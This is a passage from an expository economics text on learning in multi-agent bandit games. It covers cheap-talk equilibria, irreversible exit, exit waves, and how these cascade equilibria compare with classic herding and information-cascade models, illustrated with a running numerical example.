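2. At the start of date 5, each agent reports whether she has had a success.
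3. If either has, both pull forever. If neither has, they know of eight failures and both play safe.
4. If an agent skips her pull at date 2, 3 or 4, the other concludes that she has had a success, pulls forever and reports nothing.
5. If an agent skips her pull at date 1, the other cannot take this as a sign of success, because she has not yet tried the arm. The agents then report their results honestly and play an equilibrium of the game with public payoffs.

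The plan is worth 0.273 per period to each agent, as much as the planner could achieve.

Delay helps partly because it keeps the agents from becoming discouraged. After three failures each, two agents who had shared their results would put the probability that the arm is good at 0.208, and neither would pull again, whereas agents who had not shared would still put it at 0.339.

The delayed results also give agents a reason to continue. At date 4, an agent with three failures loses 0.032 on average on the pull itself, but making it lets her hear about four of the other agent's pulls. The table compares pulling with skipping at each date for an agent who has had only failures. The last column shows the case where the other agent instead takes a skipped pull as a sign of failure and both agents then report honestly.

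| Date | Belief | Value of following the plan | Value of skipping, if the other then pulls forever | Value of skipping, if the other infers failure and both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.273 | not possible | at most 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.226 | 0.121 | at most 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.192 | 0.071 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 0.180 |

The limit on π matters when there are three or more agents. To deter a skipped pull at date 1, the plan must be worth more than the public-payoff equilibrium that would follow the skip. For two agents, Heidhues and colleagues prove this by showing that the agents would always benefit from seeing one extra result for free. A larger group may not benefit, because one extra failure can discourage the agents from a whole round of joint pulls, and the group then loses several results. A low π avoids this problem, and π is low whenever periods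 are short.

Sometimes an agent can also learn for certain that the arm is bad, as when a research team finds that its project is impossible. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that agents should announce this news at once and hold back only their successes. An agent who knows that the arm is bad will earn 0 whatever the other agent believes, so she has no reason to lie.

Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, recommend a similar policy for a designer who controls what people find out about a new technology. People are tempted to put off investing to learn from others' experience. The designer does best to report bad news openly and delay good news, which speeds up adoption and makes everyone better off.

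### How to read a skipped pull

The fourth step of the construction again relies on the odd inference that an agent who chose the safe arm has succeeded. Heidhues and colleagues defend it by suggesting that the other agent might reason that only someone who already knew the risky arm was good would be careless enough to skip a pull. Their alternative equilibria instead treat a skipped pull as a sign of failure.

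In the running example, this change makes the fourth pull unattractive, because an agent who skips it still hears the other's four results at date 5. Skipping is worth 0.180 to her and pulling only 0.173, so the plan fails.

Heidhues and colleagues solve the problem by assuming a prior so high that every planned pull yields a gain on average. Such a prior exists because an agent who sees only her own failures becomes pessimistic more slowly than a planner who sees everyone's.

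If the other values of the running example stay the same, the construction requires a prior of about 0.83. The planner would then have each agent pull seven times. After seven failures of her own, an agent's belief has only just fallen to 0.5, but it drops to 0.173 once the agents share all fourteen failures.

This threshold is higher than necessary, as Heidhues and colleagues note, because the agents could respond more harshly to a skipped pull. In the running example, they could stop talking after a skipped fourth pull. The agent who skipped it would then have to infer the other's results from her move at date 5, and could not join her until date 6. That reduces the value of skipping to 0.162, below the 0.173 from pulling. The four-pull plan can therefore survive at a prior of 0.5 even if the agents read a skipped pull as a sign of failure.

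### Trusting an announcement that looks false

Renault and colleagues object to another belief in these equilibria. An agent who hears the other announce a success remains certain that the risky arm is good, even if she then sees the announcer choose the safe arm, which would naturally imply that the announcer had lied. They suggest that such behaviour "may be deemed undesirable", and their requirement of reasonable beliefs excludes it.

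The pessimistic beliefs in Heidhues and colleagues' paper do not rule it out, because they apply only to an agent who is still unsure about the arm, and an agent who has just heard of a success is already certain.

The defence based on carelessness could apply here too, since the announcer may have had a success and then chosen the safe arm by mistake. Sequential equilibrium allows this inference if agents falsely announce a success far less often than successful agents choose the safe arm by mistake. The definition does not restrict which mistake is rarer.

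Without this lasting trust, the agents would no longer have a reason to be honest. Suppose that both agents in the running example have had four failures by the start of date 5. If both admit it, they stop exploring and earn 0 from then on. Now suppose that one of them claims a success and then plays safe:

- At date 5 the other agent believes her and pulls, but sees her choose the safe arm.
- If the other agent still trusts the announcement, she pulls forever. The liar learns nothing and gains nothing.
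- If the other agent realises that she was deceived, she continues at date 6 only if her pull at date 5 succeeded. The liar sees this and can join her at date 7.

A lie that the other agent recognizes is worth δ²pπE1 to the liar. Her belief at this point is 0.144, so the lie is worth about 0.023, while telling the truth is worth 0.

In the game without messages, an agent could bluff only by pulling the risky arm. Once her belief was below the encouragement cutoff, the expected loss from that pull outweighed any gain from the bluff. Lying involves no such loss, so an agent with only failures would gain from it at any belief above zero. The other agent would then have no reason to believe an announcement of success. The same problem arises if the agents report after every pull, and it remains if they read skipped pulls as failures. Of the two questionable beliefs, trust in announcements is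 therefore harder to do without.

The difficulty disappears if agents can prove their successes. An agent with only failures could not then falsely claim a success, and the other agent could reasonably remain certain whatever the announcer did next. Heidhues and colleagues point out that their equilibria still work in this case, because a successful agent does not care what the other believes and so is willing to hold back her proof until the agreed date.

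### Switching arms as a code

In these equilibria, the agents exchange information only once if everyone follows the plan. Heidhues and colleagues observe that one period of play could replace that exchange if each agent pulls when she has had a success and plays safe otherwise. In the running example, this gives the cascade equilibrium in which each agent makes four pulls. It is worth 0.265 to each agent instead of 0.273, because an agent with only failures has to spend date 5 at the safe arm before she can join a successful agent at the risky arm.

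For Heidhues and colleagues, the more important role of talk is to settle what happens after an agent departs from the plan. If the agents can report honestly, they can always return to an equilibrium of the game with public payoffs. Heidhues and colleagues left open which equilibria exist without communication, and Renault and colleagues describe their own paper as a follow-up in that sense.

A study of a game without talk, however, has to make sure that the agents cannot use their moves as a language. Two agents might agree, for example, that switching briefly to the safe arm and back means "I have had a success" and that staying put means "I have not". With more switches, they could send messages of any length.

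Agents lose more by signaling through their moves when each move must last a full period. In the running example, a successful agent who plays safe for one period gives up 0.1, and an agent with four failures who pulls once loses 0.042 on average. If the same moves took only a hundredth of a period, these losses would be about 0.001 and 0.0004. In continuous time, an agent can make the loss as small as she likes by switching quickly enough. The agents could then do through their moves whatever they could do with messages that didn't affect their payoffs, even though the model includes no messages.

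Free switching would also undermine the argument for reasonable beliefs, because a successful agent could switch to the safe arm and back just to send a signal.

For these reasons Renault and colleagues regard separate periods as critical to their model.

Heidhues and colleagues also use separate periods, but they can safely study what happens as the periods become very short because their agents can talk anyway. They find that the theorem then no longer needs an especially optimistic prior. For any prior above the planner's cutoff in continuous time, the planner's symmetric plan is an equilibrium if the periods are short enough. An agent who skips the first pull now saves very little but still loses the benefit of the whole plan.

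This result depends on agents reading later skipped pulls as signs of success. In the version where agents read skipped pulls as signs of failure, shorter periods do not help, because an agent must still expect to make money throughout the exploration phase. With the payoffs, discount rate and success rate of the running example, that version would require a prior of about 0.84 as the period length approaches zero.

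## When stopping cannot be undone

In the models so far, an agent who switches to the safe arm can return to the risky one. *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2007) studies a game in which the switch is final. The 2004 working paper of the same title gives the example of fishermen who go out at night. Each can count the boats still at sea but cannot see what the others have caught, and going out again would incur a large fixed cost.

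A lone agent loses nothing if she cannot return to the risky arm after leaving it. She learns nothing at the safe arm, so she never wants to go back. In a group she might want to, because she can learn from the others' later moves that the risky arm is good. Making exit final therefore removes free riding. An agent must either keep taking the risk of exploring or leave, and once she has left she cannot use anything the others find.

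The rule also breaks the cascade equilibrium of the running example, in which each agent switches at date 6 if her first five pulls have all failed. With reversible choices, either agent could switch to the safe arm, watch the other's move at date 6, and then come back. If leaving is final, she has to make a sixth pull to keep the risky arm available. The pull alone is worth −0.006, but the chance to learn of the other's success adds 0.119, so she gains 0.113 by staying.

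### Private and posterior beliefs

Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish two beliefs. An agent's private belief uses only her own payoffs, and is what she would believe if she were alone. Her posterior belief also takes account of whether the other agent is still in the game and, if not, when she left. While the other agent is still in, Bayes' rule connects the two beliefs as follows:

posterior odds = private odds × P(other still in | good arm) / P(other still in | bad arm).

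If the other agent has left, the ratio instead compares the probabilities of her leaving on that particular date.

In a cascade equilibrium, the ratio is 1 before the stopping date. At that date it becomes infinite if the other agent pulls, and 0.8^5, or about 0.33, if she switches after five failures.

The ratio depends on the other agent's strategy. If she plans to leave only when her private belief is below 0.001, seeing her stay is hardly informative, but if she plans to leave whenever it is below 0.99, seeing her stay is excellent news. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore describe strategies in terms of private beliefs, which an agent can compute without knowing the others' strategies.

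### Cutoffs that fall while the other agent stays

In a cutoff strategy, an agent leaves as soon as her private belief falls to a certain level, which can depend on the date and on who else has left. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of their game consists of such strategies, so nobody randomises.

Their proof relies on payoffs that vary continuously, so that an agent's belief has no chance of landing exactly where she would be indifferent. They also assume that one payoff can move a belief arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but never all the way. The running example violates both assumptions, since a success there is conclusive and all agents with the same number of failures have the same private belief.

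With two agents, the cutoffs have the following properties:

- While the other agent stays, an agent's cutoff is always below the single-agent cutoff and never rises from one date to the next.
- For at least one agent, and for both if their strategies are the same, the cutoff falls towards zero as long as the other stays.
- Once the other agent has left, the cutoff on the private belief no longer changes. The remaining agent faces a lone agent's problem and leaves when her posterior belief reaches the single-agent cutoff.

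An agent will keep playing the risky arm at a lower private belief if the other agent is still playing it, for two reasons. The other agent's presence is good news about the arm, and her possible departure later would also be informative. Rosenberg and colleagues prove, only for two agents, that the cutoff belief for continuing falls the longer the other agent stays. The result looks obvious because the news improves as she stays, but the proof is long because the value of waiting for further information also changes over time, and may not change in the same direction.

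A departure can be good news on balance. An agent who leaves at date 20 reveals that her belief has now fallen to her cutoff, but also that it had stayed above her cutoffs until then. The other agent may therefore end up more optimistic than she would be from her own payoffs alone.

For any number of agents, everyone eventually leaves a bad arm, for the same reason as when choices are reversible. With a good arm, there is a positive probability that nobody ever leaves. But some may abandon it after a run of bad luck, so the outcome is only partly efficient.

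### A game with three dates

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the model with a game that has three dates and no discounting, in which each pull pays 1 or −1. A good arm pays 1 with probability q and a bad arm with probability 1−q, where q is above one half. Their general theorems do not cover this example because its payoffs take only two values.

When q is 0.75, a lone agent enters if her prior is at least 0.362. Two agents who can see each other's payoffs enter at priors as low as 0.343, because each gets twice as much information.

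If payoffs are hidden and the prior is fairly low, an agent leaves at the second date if her first payoff was −1 and stays if it was 1, so her move reveals her first payoff. An agent still in at the third date stays unless her own second payoff and the other's first were both −1. In this equilibrium, entering is worthwhile if the prior is at least 0.357. The working paper puts the threshold at 1−q, or 0.25, but that calculation leaves out the cost of entry. At a prior of 0.25, an agent who entered would lose about 0.20 on average.

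In the model, both agents are worse off with hidden payoffs than with public ones when the prior is 0.9 and q is 0.787. The working paper also states that hidden payoffs can make both agents better off, and gives these values as an example. After a first payoff of −1, an agent's belief is still 0.709, above the 0.404 at which she would leave. Nobody leaves at the second date, so the agents learn nothing from each other, and each can expect a total of about 1.390. With public payoffs, both also stay until the third date, but each then decides using four results instead of two, which raises her expected total to about 1.407.

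The claim fails in this example whatever the values are, because an agent who sees the other's payoffs already knows everything it could learn from the other's moves in time to use it.

### Large groups that learn the truth at once

With many agents, even a small difference in how often they leave a good arm and a bad one is enough to distinguish the two. Suppose everyone pulls once and then decides whether to leave. An agent who stays for one more pull will see how many others have left, and in a very large group she can infer the arm's quality from this number. So she compares leaving now with making one more pull and then learning the truth. She is indifferent at the lower bound on all the cutoffs in the basic model, which is 1/11 for the running example's payoffs and discount factor.

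Rosenberg and colleagues show that as the group grows, every agent's cutoff at this date approaches that belief. The unluckiest agents leave. At the next date, almost all the remaining agents stay if few left and leave if many did, whatever their own payoffs.

For example, suppose payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for a good arm or −1 for a bad one. With a prior of 0.5 and δ at 0.9, an agent leaves if her first payoff is below about −1.15. About 1.6% of agents with a good arm then leave it, compared with 44% of those with a bad one. Only the 1.6% end up with the wrong arm, and they cannot return to the good one.

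Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, had described a similar sequence for markets. At first, people behave routinely, which keeps what they know private. When private information reaches a certain threshold, some of them change course, which reveals information to the market, and everyone else then responds. Caplin and Leahy apply the model to industry investment, where firms learn about demand and watch which others suspend their projects.

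Their model has a continuum of agents, meaning infinitely many, each of negligible size. Chance therefore averages out, and the state of demand determines what happens. Rosenberg and colleagues start with a finite number of agents and reach a similar outcome as the number grows. They see this as support for the simplification.

*Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning*, a Bank of Canada study, used investment projects at semiconductor plants to test Caplin and Leahy's predictions. Firms installing a significant new technology were more likely to suspend a project when other firms suspended theirs. This fits the model, since such firms have the most to learn from others. Firms can also suspend projects at the same time because they face the same fall in demand, so the evidence for learning depends on how well the study separates the two causes.

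### Waiting for others to invest

The same reasoning applies to people who have not yet started. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies players who can each invest once, at a time of their choosing. Each player's payoff depends only on her own action and the state of the economy, but her decision reveals what she knows, so the others would like to see it before making their own. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper use the example of a recession. Some firms notice risky opportunities, which is a sign that returns have recovered. But each firm would rather see whether others invest first, and if they all wait, nobody learns anything and the recession continues.

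An agent who leaves a project at some date has collected all its payoffs up to then, and an agent who invests at that date collects all the payoffs afterwards. The two sums add up to the same total whatever the date, so, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a result about when to leave is also a result about when to invest, with good and bad projects exchanged.

The important difference is that each player in Chamley and Gale's model receives her private information once, before the game starts, whereas agents in a bandit game keep learning from their own payoffs. When periods are very short, Chamley and Gale's game ends almost immediately. Murto and Välimäki (2013) explain why in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*. Delay lowers a player's payoff, so a player who would be willing to invest later without any further news would have done better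 to invest earlier. All investment therefore happens in quick succession at the start, with each decision prompting the next. If nobody invests in a round, investment stops for good, and this can happen even when investing would have been profitable.

Adding more players does not prevent such a collapse. In the working-paper version, Gale and Chamley (1992) report that beyond a certain number, extra players wait and do not change the rate of investment. In the limit, a period of low investment leads either to a surge or to a collapse.

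In Murto and Välimäki's 2013 model, private information still arrives only once, but the best time to invest depends on the state instead of being either now or never. Investment spreads out over time, but in a large group almost everyone invests at nearly the same moment. That moment is random and usually too late, though people still do better than they would alone. In one example, the best date is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, each person's signal is right three times in four, and the loss is the square of the timing error. The average loss is 0.1875 for a person alone and 0.125 in a large group, but it would be zero if everyone in the group pooled their signals.

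### Random waves of exit

The sudden revelation in large groups depends on agents being able to become very pessimistic after a single period. In the running example, one failure lowers the belief only from 0.5 to 0.444, so nobody is ready to leave after the first pull. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki 2010; journal version 2011) studies agents who become pessimistic slowly, as in the running example. There too, a success is conclusive, and all agents who have had only failures hold the same belief. The general model also allows the arm to be good for some agents and bad for others, but here it has the same quality for everyone.

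Nobody leaves before the point where a lone agent would, so until then nobody learns anything from the others. After that, in the only symmetric equilibrium, agents without a success randomise between staying and leaving. If they all left together, each would rather stay a moment longer to see what the others do. If they all stayed, their staying would reveal nothing, and each would then leave, as a lone agent with the same belief would.

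In the running example, when exit is final, each agent with five failures leaves at date 6 with probability about 0.47. Suppose both stay and one of them fails again. Her own six failures alone would lower her belief to 0.208, but the other agent's decision to stay raises it to 0.295, which is high enough for her to pull again.

When periods are very short, these decisions follow a pattern. Murto and Välimäki (2006), in *Learning in a Model of Exit*, give simple formulas for it. Let n be the number of agents still in, and let s be the probability that any one of them has already had a success if the arm is good. As long as nobody leaves, each agent without a success leaves at the rate

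λ / [(n−1)s].

At this rate, her belief stays at the single-agent cutoff because two effects cancel. Her own lack of success lowers her log odds at rate λ, while each of the n−1 others who stays raises them at s times the rate at which agents leave.

When somebody leaves, the belief of everyone without a success drops. Each now has a reason to leave at once, but if all of them did, any one of them would again do better to wait and watch. So each leaves with a probability just high enough that, if nobody leaves, the belief returns to the cutoff. If someone leaves, the belief falls further and there is another round. Murto and Välimäki call this an exit wave. It ends either with a round in which nobody leaves or with a collapse, in which all the remaining agents without a success leave. The wave takes almost no time, because the agents can react to each other almost instantly.

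For example, a large group in continuous time might have a discount rate r of 0.1, a success rate λ of 0.2, equal stakes and a prior of 0.5. The single-agent cutoff is then 0.25, and an agent without a success reaches it after about 5.5 periods, when s is two-thirds. If one agent leaves at that point, the others' belief falls to 0.1. In the next round, an average of 1.65 agents leave if the arm is bad and 0.55 if it is good. The chance that nobody leaves and the wave stops is 19% if the arm is bad and 58% if it is good.

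### Why large groups remain unpredictable

Murto and Välimäki prove that chance does not average out even in a group of thousands, although it does in the models of Caplin and Leahy and of Rosenberg and colleagues. If a sizeable share of the agents were likely to leave in the same short period, their departures would reveal the arm's quality almost perfectly. An agent would lose almost nothing by waiting one short period to see those departures, so nobody would want to be among those who left.

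Each agent therefore becomes less likely to leave as the group grows, and the average number who leave in a round stays about the same. In the example, that average is 1.65 whether the group has a thousand members or a million. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, and is as unpredictable in the larger group as in the smaller one. So the decisions of a handful of agents determine when everyone else finds out.

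If the arm is good, only a limited number of agents leave by mistake, however large the group, so almost everyone in a large group stays. A lone agent with these values would abandon a good arm one time in three. If the arm is bad, everyone eventually leaves, but too late. In the example, the collapse comes at a rate of 0.2 per period after agents reach the cutoff, so they stay about five periods longer on average than they would alone.

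These two effects cancel exactly. At the cutoff, an agent believes the arm has a 25% chance of being good. The near-certainty of keeping a good arm raises her expected payoff by 0.25, and the extra time she expects to spend at a bad arm lowers it by the same amount. More generally, no agent does better in the symmetric equilibrium than she would alone. While nobody is willing to leave, agents learn nothing from each other, and once they are willing to leave, staying is worth no more to them than leaving.

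This exact result depends on identical agents. If their costs of staying differ, those with low costs can learn from the departures of those with high costs, and they do better than they would alone.

Agents can also do better by leaving in a fixed order. In the running example, suppose one agent leaves at date 6 if all her pulls have failed, while the other stays for a sixth pull to see whether the first leaves. The second agent gains, and the first gets what she would have earned alone. The table compares the payoffs per period with those from earlier arrangements.

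| Arrangement | One agent | The other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each explores alone | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Final exit, both randomise | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Final exit, in a fixed order | 0.199 | 0.243 |
| Reversible choices, cascade equilibrium with five pulls each | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Planner | 0.273 | 0.273 |

Murto and Välimäki show that when periods are short, leaving one at a time gives the agents the highest total payoff of any Nash equilibrium of the exit game. Someone has to leave first, but an agent who reveals her failures by leaving can no longer learn from the others, so agents are reluctant to do it. In a cascade equilibrium with reversible choices, an agent reveals her failures just as clearly but can return a period later if another agent has succeeded.

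### When watching the other agent adds nothing

Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (journal version 2013), studied two agents in continuous time whose exits are final. The qualities of their risky arms may differ but are correlated. If the correlation is positive and the agents see only each other's actions, then in every Nash equilibrium an agent who leaves without a success does so when her posterior belief equals the single-agent cutoff. This includes equilibria in which the agents alternate as the one who might leave next.

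An agent who sees the other's actions leaves at the same belief as a lone agent, which is 0.25 with the values used above, because only bad news can arrive suddenly from the other agent. Suppose she is at the cutoff and considers staying for a very short time. If she has a success, she will stay for good. If the other agent leaves, she will want to leave even more. If neither happens, she is as ready to leave as before. Only the chance of her own success can justify staying, as it would if she were alone.

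The other agent's continued presence is good news, but it accumulates gradually, so it slows the fall of her belief without changing the belief at which she leaves. In the large groups that Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille study, agents wait until their belief is far below the single-agent cutoff, because good news can arrive all at once. A whole period passes between decisions, and if only a few agents leave during it, that proves the arm is good.

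The result reverses if the agents can see each other's payoffs. The sudden news is then good news, the other agent's success, and is worth waiting for. Each agent is willing to continue below the single-agent cutoff as long as the other does. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille find a range of equilibria in which both agents stop at the same date. Their argument carries over to two agents who share the same arm. With the values used above, they could stop at any belief between 0.25 and 0.167, the planner's cutoff. Final exit can therefore make full cooperation possible, because neither agent can stop experimenting and keep watching the other.

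If the arms are negatively correlated, one agent's departure suggests to the other that her own arm is the better one. When payoffs are hidden, agents therefore keep using their risky arms even at beliefs below the single-agent cutoff, hoping to see the other leave.

### Why reversible choices lead to different results

Hiding payoffs therefore has a different effect when exit is final. The table shows how far beliefs fall before two agents who share an arm abandon it.

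| | Payoffs visible | Payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible choices | To about the single-agent cutoff | With some chance, to the encouragement cutoff p̂ or lower, if beliefs are reasonable |
| Final exit, continuous time | To any level between the single-agent cutoff and the planner's cutoff | To the single-agent cutoff, until the other agent leaves |

With visible payoffs, final exit can prolong exploration because nobody can watch for free.

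When payoffs are hidden, an agent can bluff another into returning from the safe arm, but not if exit is final. She can still persuade an agent who is exploring to stay longer, but that agent reveals her failures only when she leaves, so the first agent learns of them later.

Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille caution that the comparison with earlier work on reversible choices is not exact. The bluffing results hold only when time is divided into separate periods, while the result that watching others adds nothing holds in continuous time. Murto and Välimäki made exit final because firms in continuous time could otherwise signal their results by leaving and quickly re-entering.

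## Herding models in economics and how cascade equilibria differ from them

Economists mostly use "cascade" for models in which each person chooses only once, after seeing earlier choices. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) showed that people who sensibly learn from earlier choices may all do the same thing instead of using their own information, and that the result is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch reached a similar conclusion the same year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

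Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, retells Banerjee's best-known example. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. They all start with a probability of 0.51 that A is better, and each has one equally reliable private signal. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. It cancels his own, which leaves him with the prior, so he goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same problem he did. All one hundred go to A, although their combined signals would show almost for certain that B is better.

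### The two-signal model

In the simplest version of the model, a project is equally likely to be good or bad. People decide in a fixed order whether to adopt it. Each sees all earlier decisions and has one private signal, which is right with probability p. Anyone who then finds good and bad equally likely tosses a coin. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol in their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

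Let p be 0.7. Ann has only her signal, so she adopts if it is good and rejects if it is bad. Anyone watching can tell which signal she had.

Suppose Ann adopts. If Bob's signal is also good, he adopts. If his signal is bad, it cancels Ann's and he tosses a coin. He therefore adopts with probability 0.85 if the project is good and 0.65 if it is bad, so his adoption is weaker evidence than Ann's that the project is good.

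If Bob adopts as well, Carol's belief develops as follows when her own signal is bad.

| What Carol takes into account | Odds that the project is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Ann adopted | 2.33 | 0.700 |
| Bob adopted | 3.05 | 0.753 |
| Her own signal is bad | 1.31 | 0.567 |

Carol adopts whether her signal is good or bad, so her decision reveals nothing about it. The next person starts from the same 0.753 and adopts too, as does everyone after that. If Ann and Bob had both rejected, everyone after them would reject too. If they had made different choices, Carol would know that their signals conflicted and would be in the same position Ann started in.

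The probability of a wrong cascade follows from the first pair. If the project is good, both Ann and Bob adopt with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. With the remaining probability of 0.21 they differ and the process starts again with the next pair. Everyone therefore ends up rejecting a good project with probability 0.195/0.79, or about 0.247. By symmetry, they adopt a bad one equally often. For any p, the probability of a correct cascade is

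p(p+1) / [2(1−p+p²)].

A person who used only her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time. Seeing earlier decisions, no matter how many, lowers the error rate only to about 25%. If people could see each other's signals, late arrivals would almost never be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, however accurate the signals are, people who see only actions get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing signals.

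### Herds without cascades

In the two-signal model, informational cascades and herds occur together, but in general they are different. Banerjee used "herding" to mean roughly what Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called an informational cascade, which has added to the confusion.

Vives gives an example by Douglas Gale of a herd without a cascade. Each person's signal is a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a project pays everyone who invests the sum of all the signals. The first person invests if her signal is above 0. If she does, the others expect her signal to be 0.5 on average, so the second invests unless his is below −0.5. After two investments, the third stays out only if his signal is below −0.75, and after three, the fourth stays out only if hers is below −0.875. Nobody ignores their own signal, because a sufficiently bad one would always change the decision. But such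 signals become so rare that, once the first person has invested, there is about a 58% chance that everyone after her invests, however long the line is.

Whether people eventually get it right depends on how strong a single signal can be. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, call signals bounded if the belief that a signal produces on its own always stays a certain distance from 0 and 1. Take a signal s between 0 and 1 and two equally likely states:

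- If the density of s is 1/2 + s in the good state and 3/2 − s in the bad one, the signal alone gives a belief between 0.25 and 0.75. It is bounded.
- If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, the belief is s itself and can come as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. The signal is unbounded.

With unbounded signals, someone eventually arrives with private evidence strong enough to overturn any mistaken consensus, so in the long run everyone chooses correctly. If signals are bounded, people can end up choosing the wrong option forever. When bounded signals can take only finitely many values, a true information cascade must form. When they can take infinitely many, people's actions may become less and less informative without ever becoming completely uninformative, as in Gale's example. A herd forms with probability 1 in all these cases.

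Learning from unbounded signals can still be very slow. As the consensus becomes more convincing, fewer people have a signal strong enough to break it, so each act of conformity reveals less. In a two-state model that Vives cites, the public belief approaches the truth no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of people who have acted. If signals were visible, it would do so exponentially fast. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish extremely rare, extremely strong signals from bounded ones.

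### What changes when evidence comes from acting

In the running example, a success is conclusive but a failure is only weak evidence, so the result of one pull is neither a bounded nor an unbounded signal.

Suppose that people in a line each saw one such result for free before choosing once between the arms. With the stakes of the running example, anyone who had seen only failures would choose the safe arm. But a person who saw a success would choose the risky arm however many others had refused it, and everyone after her would know that she had seen a success. If the risky arm is good, a line of refusals would therefore eventually end, on average with the fifth person, so no wrong herd could last.

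In the cascade equilibrium where two agents make five pulls each, a good arm fails on all ten pulls with probability 0.107, and both agents then play safe forever. This wrong herd lasts because the agents get no further results once they stop pulling. The first ten people in the line would be equally likely to miss a good arm, but the eleventh would bring a new result.

The table sets the classic models beside cascade equilibria.

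| | Banerjee; Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch | Cascade equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | One per person, never revised | One per agent in every period, reversible |
| Private evidence | At most one signal per person, free | One result per pull of the risky arm, none from the safe arm |
| Foresight | No role, since nobody moves twice | Agents weigh what they and others will learn later |
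| Timing | Fixed order | Everyone moves in every period, and the equilibrium sets the stopping dates |
| Lasting mistakes | On any wrong option | On the safe arm only |

Economists have changed some of these features one at a time. If people in the two-signal model have to pay for their signals, even a tiny price stops everyone after the first from buying one. Suppose Ann buys a signal and adopts. A good signal would only confirm Bob's choice to adopt, and a bad one would leave him indifferent, so he copies her without buying one. Everyone after him does the same. With p at 0.7, the whole line is then wrong 30% of the time instead of about 25%.

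That version is closer to a bandit problem, since it discourages people from producing evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish this problem from the failure to pass on existing evidence, and point out that either can occur without the other. They cite a model in which everyone sees all past payoffs. One action pays 1 or −1 and another pays 2 or −2. If early evidence favours the first action and it turns out to pay 1, people may keep using it and never try the second, which might have paid 2.

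Letting people choose when to act can make the outcome depend on even less information. In a model by Zhang (1997) that the survey describes, people know how accurate their own signals are but not anyone else's. Those with better signals have less to gain from waiting, so the best-informed person acts first. Everyone else copies her immediately, so the whole group's decision rests on one signal. In Chamley and Gale's model, by contrast, investors may all wait and learn nothing. In a cascade equilibrium with a common stopping date, the agents reveal their results at the same time, so one agent moving first can't cause the others' evidence to be lost.

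### Where the information cascade is

Narayanan describes a recurring theme of the herding literature, the information cascade, in which short-sighted agents ignore their own information when they can infer enough from earlier actions. His equilibria contain such a cascade at some dates but not at others.

Before the stopping date, both agents in the running example pull regardless of their private results, so their moves reveal as little as Carol's did.

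But neither is following the other, since each makes only the five pulls she would make alone. The agents also spend the uninformative phase on the risky arm, so they keep producing evidence. Carol's signal is lost to everyone after her because she never acts again, whereas an agent who has failed four times by date 5 keeps that evidence and can still reveal it. The quiet period in Caplin and Leahy's model of markets is similar.

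At date 6 each agent's move depends entirely on her private results, whereas people in an information cascade ignore their own information. The other agents can learn everything that matters from her one choice between two arms, because it makes no difference whether she has had one success or several.

After both have switched, they know of ten failures and believe the arm is good with probability 0.097. Neither has any private evidence left to ignore. Renault and colleagues make the same point in a proof about their turn-taking game, where they show that once one player has stopped and the second player's next choice has revealed whether the second succeeded, the first has nothing more to learn from him.

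A broader definition does cover this last phase. In discussing costly signals, Bikhchandani and colleagues extend the term to people who choose not to acquire an available signal and act without it. Two agents at the safe arm fit that description. Either could get another result by pulling the risky arm, but the result is worth less to them than what they would give up to get it.

The two kinds of cascade also differ in how easily new evidence would break them. The survey calls a cascade fragile if publishing one more signal of the kind each person has might make people's actions depend on their own signals again. In the two-signal model with p at 0.7, the next published signal would contradict an established cascade about 40% of the time, and the next person would then go back to using her own signal. If the two agents at the safe arm saw the result of one more pull, only a success would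 bring them back to the risky arm, and they would expect one with probability 0.097 × 0.2, or about 2%. People in the two-signal model stop revealing information as soon as the evidence slightly outweighs one person's signal, whereas the two agents stop after pooling ten results, which leaves them far below the belief at which either would have stopped alone.

### When one stop triggers another

When agents stop at different dates, the pattern looks more like the popular idea of a cascade, because one agent's stop leads another to stop earlier than she otherwise would. Narayanan uses the word in this sense when he describes agents who keep exploring to avoid starting "a cascade too soon".

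In the earlier example, where the two agents have priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the sceptic stops at date 4 and the optimist at date 5 if every pull fails. At date 4 the sceptic's move reveals her results, but the optimist's reveals nothing because she would pull whatever her results were. The uninformative phase therefore ends at different times for different agents, and one agent can already be at the safe arm while another still has results that nobody else knows.

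The optimist stops at date 5 only because the sceptic has stopped. But she is not in an information cascade, because she would have pulled again if any of her own four pulls had succeeded. The sceptic therefore learns from her stop that all four failed, whereas nobody learned anything from Carol's adoption.

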